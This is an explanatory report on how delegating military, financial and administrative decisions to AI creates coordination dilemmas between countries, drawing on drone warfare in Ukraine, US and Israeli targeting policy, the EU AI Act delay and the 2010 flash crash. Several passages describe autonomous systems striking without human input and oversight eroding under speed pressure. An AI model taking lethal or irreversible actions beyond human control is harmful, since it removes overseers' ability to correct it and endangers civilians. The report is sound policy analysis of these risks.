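# How delegating decisions to AI creates coordination problems between countries

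## What does it mean for a country to delegate decisions to AI?

Delegating a decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make it, or shape it so strongly that the person responsible rarely changes the result. Armed forces delegate when software picks out targets or steers a weapon through the last part of an attack. Investment firms delegate when a program trades for them, and government offices do so when a model sorts the applications that an official then signs. They delegate because machines are fast, do not tire, and can go through more material than any staff could read.

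Delegating decisions to AI raises familiar worries about error and responsibility within a country. It can also lead to a coordination failure between countries, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. Each government may gain by delegating, yet all of them may end up less safe, or less able to steer events, than if they had all held back.

### The scale of delegation

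A country can delegate decisions to AI to different degrees. In decision support, the lowest degree, an AI system recommends and a person formally decides. At the highest degree, the system acts with no person involved. Writers on military AI use three phrases to describe the degree of delegation. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can only intervene to stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, no person takes part once the system has started. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it has been activated.

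Real systems move along this scale, sometimes within a single flight. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes a function called target lock, which many Ukrainian drones carry because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot shortly before impact. The pilot picks a target on the video and marks it. Software then tracks the target, and if the link fails, the drone flies the last seconds on its own.

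A person chose the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above. Ukraine's stated position, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, is that a human must make any decision to strike. But during the few seconds without a link, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian enters the camera's view or the software starts tracking the wrong vehicle.

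It takes fairly little to delegate more. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian plywood attack drone, that has no control antenna. A camera and an onboard computer handle the navigation, the search for a target and the final run. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human input. Both reports call for some caution, because the first is a Ukrainian account of an enemy weapon and the second comes from a drone developer whose claim Kyiv has not confirmed.

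A trading program can have any of the same levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, it suggests a purchase and a trader confirms it. At a higher level, the firm sets limits in advance (what to buy, how much to lose before stopping) and the program places orders by itself, faster than a person can read a price, while a supervisor watches and can switch it off. If losses can pile up before the supervisor reacts, the off switch offers little protection, and the supervisor is in practice out of the loop even if the manual describes them as on it.

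The same gap between form and practice exists at the low end of the scale, and policymakers have been slow to notice it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a system that only advises commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute the lack of scrutiny to the presumption, mistaken in their view, that a system that only makes recommendations leaves human judgment intact.

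### How delegation grows without an order

A government can delegate decisions to AI without choosing to, simply because the system produces more recommendations than its staff can review carefully. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human-led process that might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, where an AI system could generate fifty a day. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but at those rates a staff that had three and a half days for each target would now have less than half an hour, even working around the clock. The commander could hire many more checkers, discard most of the recommendations, or accept a shallower review of each. The shallower review is the easiest option at the time, and it can happen without anyone formally approving it.

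Shereshevsky is concerned that a machine that produces targets faster removes an accidental restraint on armies, even if every strike is legal. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have left many such targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to reach them.

Delegating decisions to AI can also reduce staffing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a US Army corps that used AI-assisted targeting software with twenty people and performed about as well as a cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. This is more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

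Shorter deadlines have the same effect, because a recommendation that an analyst could verify in an afternoon may be impossible to verify in two minutes. War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions more than software. When an organisation rewards speed and apparent certainty, AI-enabled work narrows the options long before a commander knows there was a choice. Others can challenge a commander who sees several plausible targets and relies too heavily on the one the AI recommends, but it is harder to argue about targets the commander was never shown.

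Commanders may also delegate decisions to AI before anyone higher up has approved it. Small Wars Journal notes that militaries write their rules for hardware that stays the same for years, but a software update can expand what a drone does within a week. Under pressure, commanders may come to see taking people out of the loop as a practical necessity.

### How readily people accept what the machine proposes

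The most common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* ranks it first among the dangers of human-machine teams. The opposite is algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice from a machine. Until recently, there was little evidence on which is more common among soldiers.

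Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared their answers with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on three features of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong.

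The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI estimates that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

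The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. That result looks shaky because the paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 rounds, and the cadets' percentage is based on 516. The count therefore seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet kept an answer that was already right, which doesn't show aversion to the advice.

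The finding that cadets made fewer errors is more reliable, though the cause is unclear. The cadets had more training, but they also knew more about AI and answered three years later than the public did. The survey, which took a median of twelve minutes, also differs greatly from a night shift in a targeting cell. Errors could be more common in practice. The study cites an earlier finding that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about as often as it was right, so months with a system that is nearly always right might produce much more trust.

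A larger experiment found evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants were strongly reluctant to follow the AI, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and that explaining the AI's reasoning reduced this reluctance. Shereshevsky, who ran what appears to be the same experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information closed the gap. He also warns against relying heavily on a single study.

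These results suggest that delegation probably doesn't grow mainly because individuals trust AI too readily, at least when they are trained and have a moment to think. The volume of work, deadlines and instructions from superiors seem more likely causes. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, staff will over-rely on it even without any bias of their own.

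### Why this becomes a problem between countries

A country that delegates decisions to AI keeps most of the benefits, such as faster attacks, fewer soldiers at risk, cheaper administration and quicker trades, but other countries share the risks. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the American security think tank CNAS, considers troops who face each other across a contested border. Human soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war," while an autonomous system follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The neighbouring country then suffers casualties from a decision it had no say in, and both countries face a crisis. Similarly, a trading program that sells off large amounts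 of an asset lowers the price for everyone who holds it, including people in other countries.

Within its own borders, a government can use the law to ban a practice that causes such spillovers, license it, or make those responsible pay for the damage. No comparable authority exists above states. They can make treaties, but nobody can compel them to sign, and a government that limits its own delegation without a matching promise from others (unilateral restraint) may fall behind. CNAS warned in 2021 that competition over speed could push militaries to remove people from decisions even if the militaries would rather keep them involved.

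The pressure to delegate is arguably weaker than it sounds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on nuclear risk, observes that leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict and that militaries want systems that work. These reasons to keep people in charge are strongest for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be ruinous, and weaker for cheap drones or financial trading.

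People who study conflict have several names for situations in which sensible choices by each side lead to a bad result. The remedies differ, so it matters which situation applies.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they take similar steps. A country that automates its air defences out of fear may frighten a neighbour into automating its missiles, even though neither planned an attack.

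In mathematics, a game is a situation where each side's result depends on what the other does. In the game called the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, by delegating) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A promise not to delegate does not help on its own, because each side would gain by breaking it.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Good evidence that people still make the other side's decisions could be enough to give it that confidence.

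In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does. A machine that cannot swerve might give one driver an advantage, but the two will collide if both use one.

Which of these describes delegation depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and the answer may differ between missile defence and finance.

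### Building AI, adopting it and letting it decide

People who talk about an "AI race" usually conflate three contests: to build more powerful AI, to adopt AI widely, and to let AI make decisions. A country can do any of these without the others. It could train the best model in the world and still require an official to weigh every decision made with its help. Its army could use AI for translation, repair schedules and supply, but have a person decide on each use of force. A country can also delegate decisions without powerful AI. If the Ukrainian account is right, the plywood Molniya drone chooses whom to attack using only a camera and a small computer.

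In 2021, the Center for a New American Security considered talk of an AI arms race overblown and described military AI as mostly the routine adoption of a new technology. But it also warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which countries field poorly tested systems for fear that others will do so first. Such race dynamics, in which each side speeds up or loosens its safeguards because it expects the other to, can arise between countries without huge budgets or leading laboratories.

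This report is about competition between countries to delegate decisions to AI. It discusses the development of more powerful systems only where that affects how much people are willing, or feel forced, to delegate.

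## Are armed forces delegating decisions because their rivals do?

Armed forces have several reasons to delegate decisions to AI. American officials who want the military to adopt AI faster often say that rivals leave them no choice, which may be true. But armed forces may also want to get past an enemy's jammers, replace pilots they cannot recruit, or use what the technology industry has begun to sell. If an army delegates because its rival does, a promise by both to hold back could relieve the pressure, but it would do much less for an army that delegates because its radio links keep failing.

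### What the United States has put on paper

The United States is the easiest country to document because it publishes much of its policy. A memo of 9 January from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sets out the department's plan to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins." He tells commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He does not define "imperfect alignment," but AI researchers use *alignment* for how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he means the same, he is asking commanders to tolerate systems that sometimes do something other than what they want.

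Hegseth's orders are mostly about adopting AI quickly. The department must be able to field new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. Planners who run an exercise without meaningful use of AI can expect a review of their funding.

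The unclassified text contains no order to let machines choose whom to attack. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents (programs that complete multi-step tasks on their own) to support decisions, from planning a campaign to executing a strike. People may still have little time to check the agents' advice, because Hegseth wants monthly reports on the lead projects to focus on how fast they deploy and how short their operational cycles are.

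A revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026, goes further, but the public knows it only through the press. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries an account by Bloomberg journalists who reviewed the document. In current systems, according to the doctrine, a human initiates actions. In the future systems it describes, AI would initiate them while a human monitors, which would put the human "on the loop" instead of "in the loop." According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

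The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, which was describing a possible future rather than the present.

As of June 2026, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, required reviews to check that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The rule may have changed since then or may be about to change. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior officers often speak as if a human must be in the loop,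 although official policy does not require it.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. It is also hard to tell from the memorandum whether the new version should be looser. The memorandum calls for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers," but also for reliable, controllable systems and "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command. A more basic difficulty, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, is that people still do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

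On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, but it does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress afterwards. It adds that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

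The command covers unmanned systems in general, so its mission may involve less delegation than its name suggests. A pilot flying a drone by remote control, for example, still makes the decisions. The Army's plans suggest delegation more strongly. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of several autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028, including "autonomous fires" (*fires* is the military word for artillery, rocket and missile attacks). But that term doesn't specify how much of the decision to fire would remain with a person.

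A federal audit provides some independent evidence of how carefully the Pentagon checks what it builds. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss: the office that helps teach these principles had authority to hire ten people, but it had filled three of the posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

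### What is known about Israel, China and Russia

Most of the detail about Israel's targeting systems comes from journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said its systems are tools that help analysts.

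If the officers' account is right, the Israeli military nominally used Lavender to support decisions but in practice delegated them to it. Their account fits poorly with the experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel were reluctant to follow an AI's advice, though people may well behave differently in a test than during a bombing campaign.

China has announced a general direction for its armed forces but revealed little about what they do. Its 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon." *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) mentions Chinese scholars who have written about a battlefield "singularity," a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Neither source establishes which decisions Chinese commanders leave to machines today.

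Some of the most specific public claims about Russia come from Ukraine, its enemy. The Ukrainian description of the self-guided Molniya drone is at least about a physical object, but one type of drone is weak evidence about the rest of Russia's arsenal.

### How one side's choices push the other

Air defence is among the oldest examples of delegating lethal decisions to machines. Since at least the 1980s, Scharre told Rodriguez, countries have had systems that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once a person has activated them. A ship's crew may have no alternative. A missile that comes into view 20 kilometres away arrives in about a minute if it flies at the speed of sound, and in about twenty seconds at three times that speed. A crew that needs thirty seconds to identify the missile and approve a shot has time to stop the slower missile but not the faster one. These systems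 have a short combat record in their automatic modes, which includes several friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air defences in 2003.

In this example, the attacker has bought a faster missile and the defender has responded by letting a machine decide, even though the attacker has not delegated any decisions.

As decisions speed up, each army can push the other to delegate more. Suppose one army uses AI to cut the time between spotting a gun and firing at it from ten minutes to two. The other army's gunners must now fire and leave within two minutes. They cannot wait for headquarters to approve each target, so their commander lets software assign targets within set limits. The first army's shells then land after the guns have gone, so it looks for ways to save another minute. Both armies have given up some control, and neither hits more targets than it did at the start.

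Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed" and compares it to predators and prey that each evolve to run faster without either gaining an advantage. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were worse but quicker.

Having more sensors also gives armies a reason to delegate. Drones and satellites produce more images than analysts can examine, and a sighting loses its value when the target moves. An army can therefore gain a lot from software that sorts the images and passes on the most promising. This saves the analysts time, but they no longer see what the software discarded. If the enemy notices that strikes come sooner after a sighting, it will move more often, leaving analysts even less time to check each sighting before it is out of date.

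Software could also use some of the time it saves to check for mistakes. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public maps might flag anomalies for a human to review. At the time, the Pentagon was investigating a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base that killed an estimated 120 children. Delegating the search for errors is very different from delegating the choice of targets, even if the same contractor supplies the software for both.

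An army that uses large numbers of drones can run short of people to fly them. In a hypothetical case, an army that wants 10,000 drones in the air needs 10,000 pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 500 people if software does the flying and one person can supervise twenty drones. An army with cheap drones and few recruits would therefore want such software. Its opponent also has a reason to automate its guns, because a defence in which a person selects each incoming drone will fail against enough of them.

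Scharre expects this to lead to swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another and adapt without instructions. He thinks the change will take several decades. Armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually, but software has no such limit. People might end up like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in a particular move.

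### Ukraine and the broken radio link

In Ukraine, jamming has probably done more than any of these pressures to encourage autonomy. A jammer near the target often drowns out the pilot's radio signal in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight, and target lock lets the drone continue to the target without that signal.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs about 125 to 145 drones for every hundred hits, down from 500 to 1,000. The estimate is well over a year old and conditions at the front change quickly, so it is better evidence of why commanders want autonomous navigation than of how well it works now.

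Figures on drone use in the war do not measure the use of autonomy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story, relays an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but does not say who made it. Scharre said in October 2025 that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly remotely controlled and did not really cooperate with each other.

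As of late 2025, the war that gives armies perhaps the strongest reasons to delegate had led mostly to narrow forms of delegation, such as target lock. One explanation is that full autonomy does not yet work well enough. Another is that armies have found alternatives. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. The cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, but it has let armies under great pressure get around jamming without giving up control.

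The Ukrainian case also suggests that delegation does not spread only by imitation. Ukraine had reason to want target lock even without seeing a Russian autonomous drone, because Russia was jamming its drones and it relied on cheap drones to make up for a shortage of conventional armour and aircraft. If both armies agreed to give up autonomous guidance, each would still lose drones to jamming every day and would have a strong reason to cheat.

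Imitation might become a more important reason to delegate later. Jammers are much less useful against drones that need no radio link, so an army has to shoot those drones down, and many will arrive faster than gunners can pick them out. One side's use of autonomous drones would then directly cause the other to let machines choose which drones to shoot.

### Is there an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there is no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.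 He also saw AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most investment in it comes from private companies that are not building weapons.

Scharre was still making this case four years later. According to the summary accompanying his interview with Rodriguez, AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and the real contest is over which military can adopt it best. He pointed out that in past military revolutions, having the tank or the aeroplane first mattered less than working out how to use it.

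This is a good argument against the phrase "arms race," but it shows less about delegation, because armed forces can delegate decisions without spending much more, and a test based on spending would miss that. Delegating may take only a software update or a hastier review. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7%, far below Wallace's threshold. Hegseth's case for the new command even rests partly on saving money, since cheap drones could replace some expensive weapons.

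Scharre thinks *security dilemma* is the better name for the competition, but he does not claim that it is harmless. He compares it to poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped spur Germany's interest in chemical weapons, and both sides suffered more without gaining a significant military advantage.

Wallace's definition may be more useful for its requirement that the spending come from the rivalry itself and not from unrelated forces at home. Hegseth's January memo fits this requirement awkwardly. It mentions "adversaries" and an "AI arms race," but it names no rival country, and it describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. The memo seems to be at least as much a plan to keep up with Silicon Valley as a response to anything China has done.

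Other official statements tie the haste to rivals more directly. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, warned in 2020 about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China." Trump complained in his June memorandum that competitors kept developing and deploying autonomous technologies, "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," while American bureaucracy held adoption back. The unpublished targeting doctrine comes closest to the claim that armed forces delegate decisions because their rivals do, since it cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason the United States may need completely autonomous systems.

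These statements show how officials justify delegation, but they are weaker evidence of why it happens. An official who wants a bigger budget or fewer rules has a reason to mention a rival even if the rival has done nothing new. Trump's memorandum gives no examples of the careless foreign systems it describes. Classified intelligence might contain some, but outsiders can't check.

Israel's experience suggests that armed forces don't need a rival's example to delegate decisions to AI. If the reporting on Lavender is accurate, the Israeli army delegated much of the judgment about whom to attack while fighting Hamas, which had no comparable system. The army had a great deal of surveillance data and a demand for more targets than its officers could produce by hand.

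Armed forces can also cut corners on safety without pressure from a rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.

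Commanders themselves are also reluctant to delegate. Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers want humans to stay in control, partly because anyone who has used AI knows that it sometimes gets things wrong. Military institutions also often resist new ways of fighting, as the cavalry did with tanks. This reluctance probably helps to explain why most drones in Ukraine still had pilots. But Scharre also thinks that what works on the battlefield will eventually decide how much armed forces delegate to AI, and the cavalry's resistance to tanks did not last.

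Rivalry seems to speed up military delegation more than it starts it. The clearest pressure to delegate comes from enemy actions in combat, such as jamming radios or firing faster missiles. Much of the rest comes from new commercial technology and overworked staff. There is much less public evidence that one country has delegated a particular decision because another country did so first.

Governments could start delegating decisions because their rivals do, even if none has yet done so. Hegseth's memo is public, so Chinese planners can read that the United States intends to accept more risk from its AI in exchange for speed. They have to plan for that whatever his reasons were, and American officials can later cite those plans as proof that the race was real.

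## How does delegating economic decisions set countries against each other?

A country that requires human judgement in banking or hiring may lose business to countries that are less strict. It can also suffer losses when automated trading goes wrong abroad, whatever rules it sets at home. Over a longer period, governments that need little work or tax from their citizens might outcompete those that still depend on theirs.

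### Competition for business

Suppose two countries each host 100 units of automated activity, such as trading or lending decisions that AI systems make for foreign-owned firms. (All numbers are invented.) Each unit is worth 0.4 to its host country's residents in wages, rents and local spending. A tax on the foreign owners would bring in another 0.1 per unit. If only one country imposes the tax, 30 of its units move to the other.

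| | The other country taxes | The other country does not tax |
|---|---|---|
| **A country that taxes gets** | 50 | 35 |
| **A country that does not tax gets** | 52 | 40 |

If both countries tax, each keeps 100 units worth 0.5 each, or 50 in total. If neither taxes, each gets 40. If only one taxes, it keeps 70 units and gets 35, while its neighbour has 130 units worth 0.4 each and gets 52.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better without the tax whatever the other does. It gets 52 instead of 50 if the other taxes, and 40 instead of 35 if the other doesn't. So neither taxes, and each gets 40 when they could both have had 50. A rule that slows the machines down, such as a human check on every refused loan, leads to the same result if the harm it prevents is worth 0.1.

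The outcome depends on how much activity moves. If only 10 units left, a country that taxed alone would get 45, more than the 40 it gets when neither taxes, so it could tax without waiting for others. A country loses by taxing alone only if more than 20 units would leave, and it gains by undercutting a neighbour that taxes only if more than 25 would arrive. If between 20 and 25 units would move, the countries are in an assurance game instead, where each is better off taxing only if the other does too.

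Older taxes on finance offer some evidence of how easily such activity moves between countries. Sweden introduced a tax on share trading in 1984 and doubled it in 1986. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that 60% of the trading in the eleven most traded Swedish share classes then moved to London. Britain has taxed share purchases for much longer without a similar exodus. Its tax applies to shares in British companies wherever they are traded, while investors could avoid the Swedish tax by using a foreign broker.

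A tax on data centres, or on programs that run inside a country, would resemble the Swedish one. A rule about decisions that affect a country's residents is much harder to escape. A bank that wants to lend to people in Lyon has to follow the rules there even if its software runs in Texas. Lending to local households is therefore probably close to the immobile case in the example, where one country can act alone. Trading on a firm's own account, or processing paperwork for clients elsewhere, could move more easily.

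Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, propose progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these measures to be much less effective if only some countries adopt them. They point out that the more valuable the business a rule prevents, the more firms gain by getting around it.

### Why the EU delayed its rules

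The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August 2026, including a requirement that people be able to oversee them. The duties cover many decisions that firms and officials might delegate, such as whom to hire, who gets credit and how to price life insurance, as well as uses in policing, migration and the courts.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed the duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the areas above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

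The reasons for the delay in the law's preamble are administrative. The technical standards for complying with the rules were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce them. Keeping the original date would have risked significantly higher costs. When Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, presented the plan in November 2025, she said, "This is not about backing down from the rules," according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the Commission blamed the delay on slow member states and companies' need for time.

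Other official statements mention competition. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the law's final adoption, Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union." A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) links the change to Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which warned that heavy regulation can hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs." The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) reported intense pressure from big technology companies and the US government.

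In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) attribute Europe's shift towards "competitiveness" to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about stifling growth.

The administrative reasons are plausible, since companies can hardly follow unfinished standards, and these reasons would explain a delay even if Europe had no rivals. But officials also wanted lighter rules for competitive reasons, and the public record does not show how much each motive contributed.

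The delay also doesn't fully match the tax example. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so a firm could not escape it by moving its office to New York while keeping its European customers. European officials mostly worried that their own companies would bear costs that competitors elsewhere did not. American pressure is different again, because one government is pressing another, which can work without any business moving.

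People disagree about how much the postponement changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, a way for Brussels to buy time. A critic quoted by Euronews in November 2025 worried instead that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if the standards are late again. It also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, a company may keep selling more units of an unchanged model. Companies therefore have sixteen more months to launch systems that may stay outside the rules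 for years, though systems for public authorities get less favourable treatment.

### When trading programs sell together

Financial firms can unintentionally hurt each other if their programs react to the same information in the same way. Suppose ten funds each own a large amount of the same bond, and each will sell $1 billion of it if the price falls far enough. Each $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.5%. Bad news pushes the price down by 2%.

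If the funds have different triggers, say 2% for the first, 3% for the second and so on, the first fund's sale brings the total fall to 2.5%, and the selling stops. If they all use the same model with a 2% trigger, all ten sell and the price falls by 7%. No single fund has made an obvious mistake, and a supervisor who tested each model separately might find nothing wrong.

Now suppose five of the funds are in a country that requires a person to approve large sales, and the approvers decide to wait. The other five funds sell anyway, and the price falls by 4.5%. The approval rule makes the fall smaller, which helps the foreign funds as much as the domestic ones. But the domestic funds still hold the bond, and if the price doesn't recover, they would have done better to sell first. Their government could make them hold more capital to absorb such losses, but it cannot order the foreign funds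 to wait.

The best-known example of automated selling is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Share prices were already down that afternoon because of the European debt crisis, and there were fewer buyers than usual.

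At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. A person had decided to sell, but a program set the pace, aiming for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold much for long, and at about 2:41 they began to sell too. Trading volume rose, so the fund company's program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

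At 2:45:28 an automatic safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The pressure to sell eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund company's program kept running until about 2:51.

There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. The pauses were sensible for each firm, but they took buyers out of the market just when buyers were most needed. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

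The pause in Chicago helped because it applied to everyone trading the contract at once. The separate pauses at trading firms made things worse, even though they gave people time to think. This suggests that human oversight could also backfire in a panic if each country imposed it separately. If a government made its banks stop and check while foreign programs kept selling, it would remove buyers from the market.

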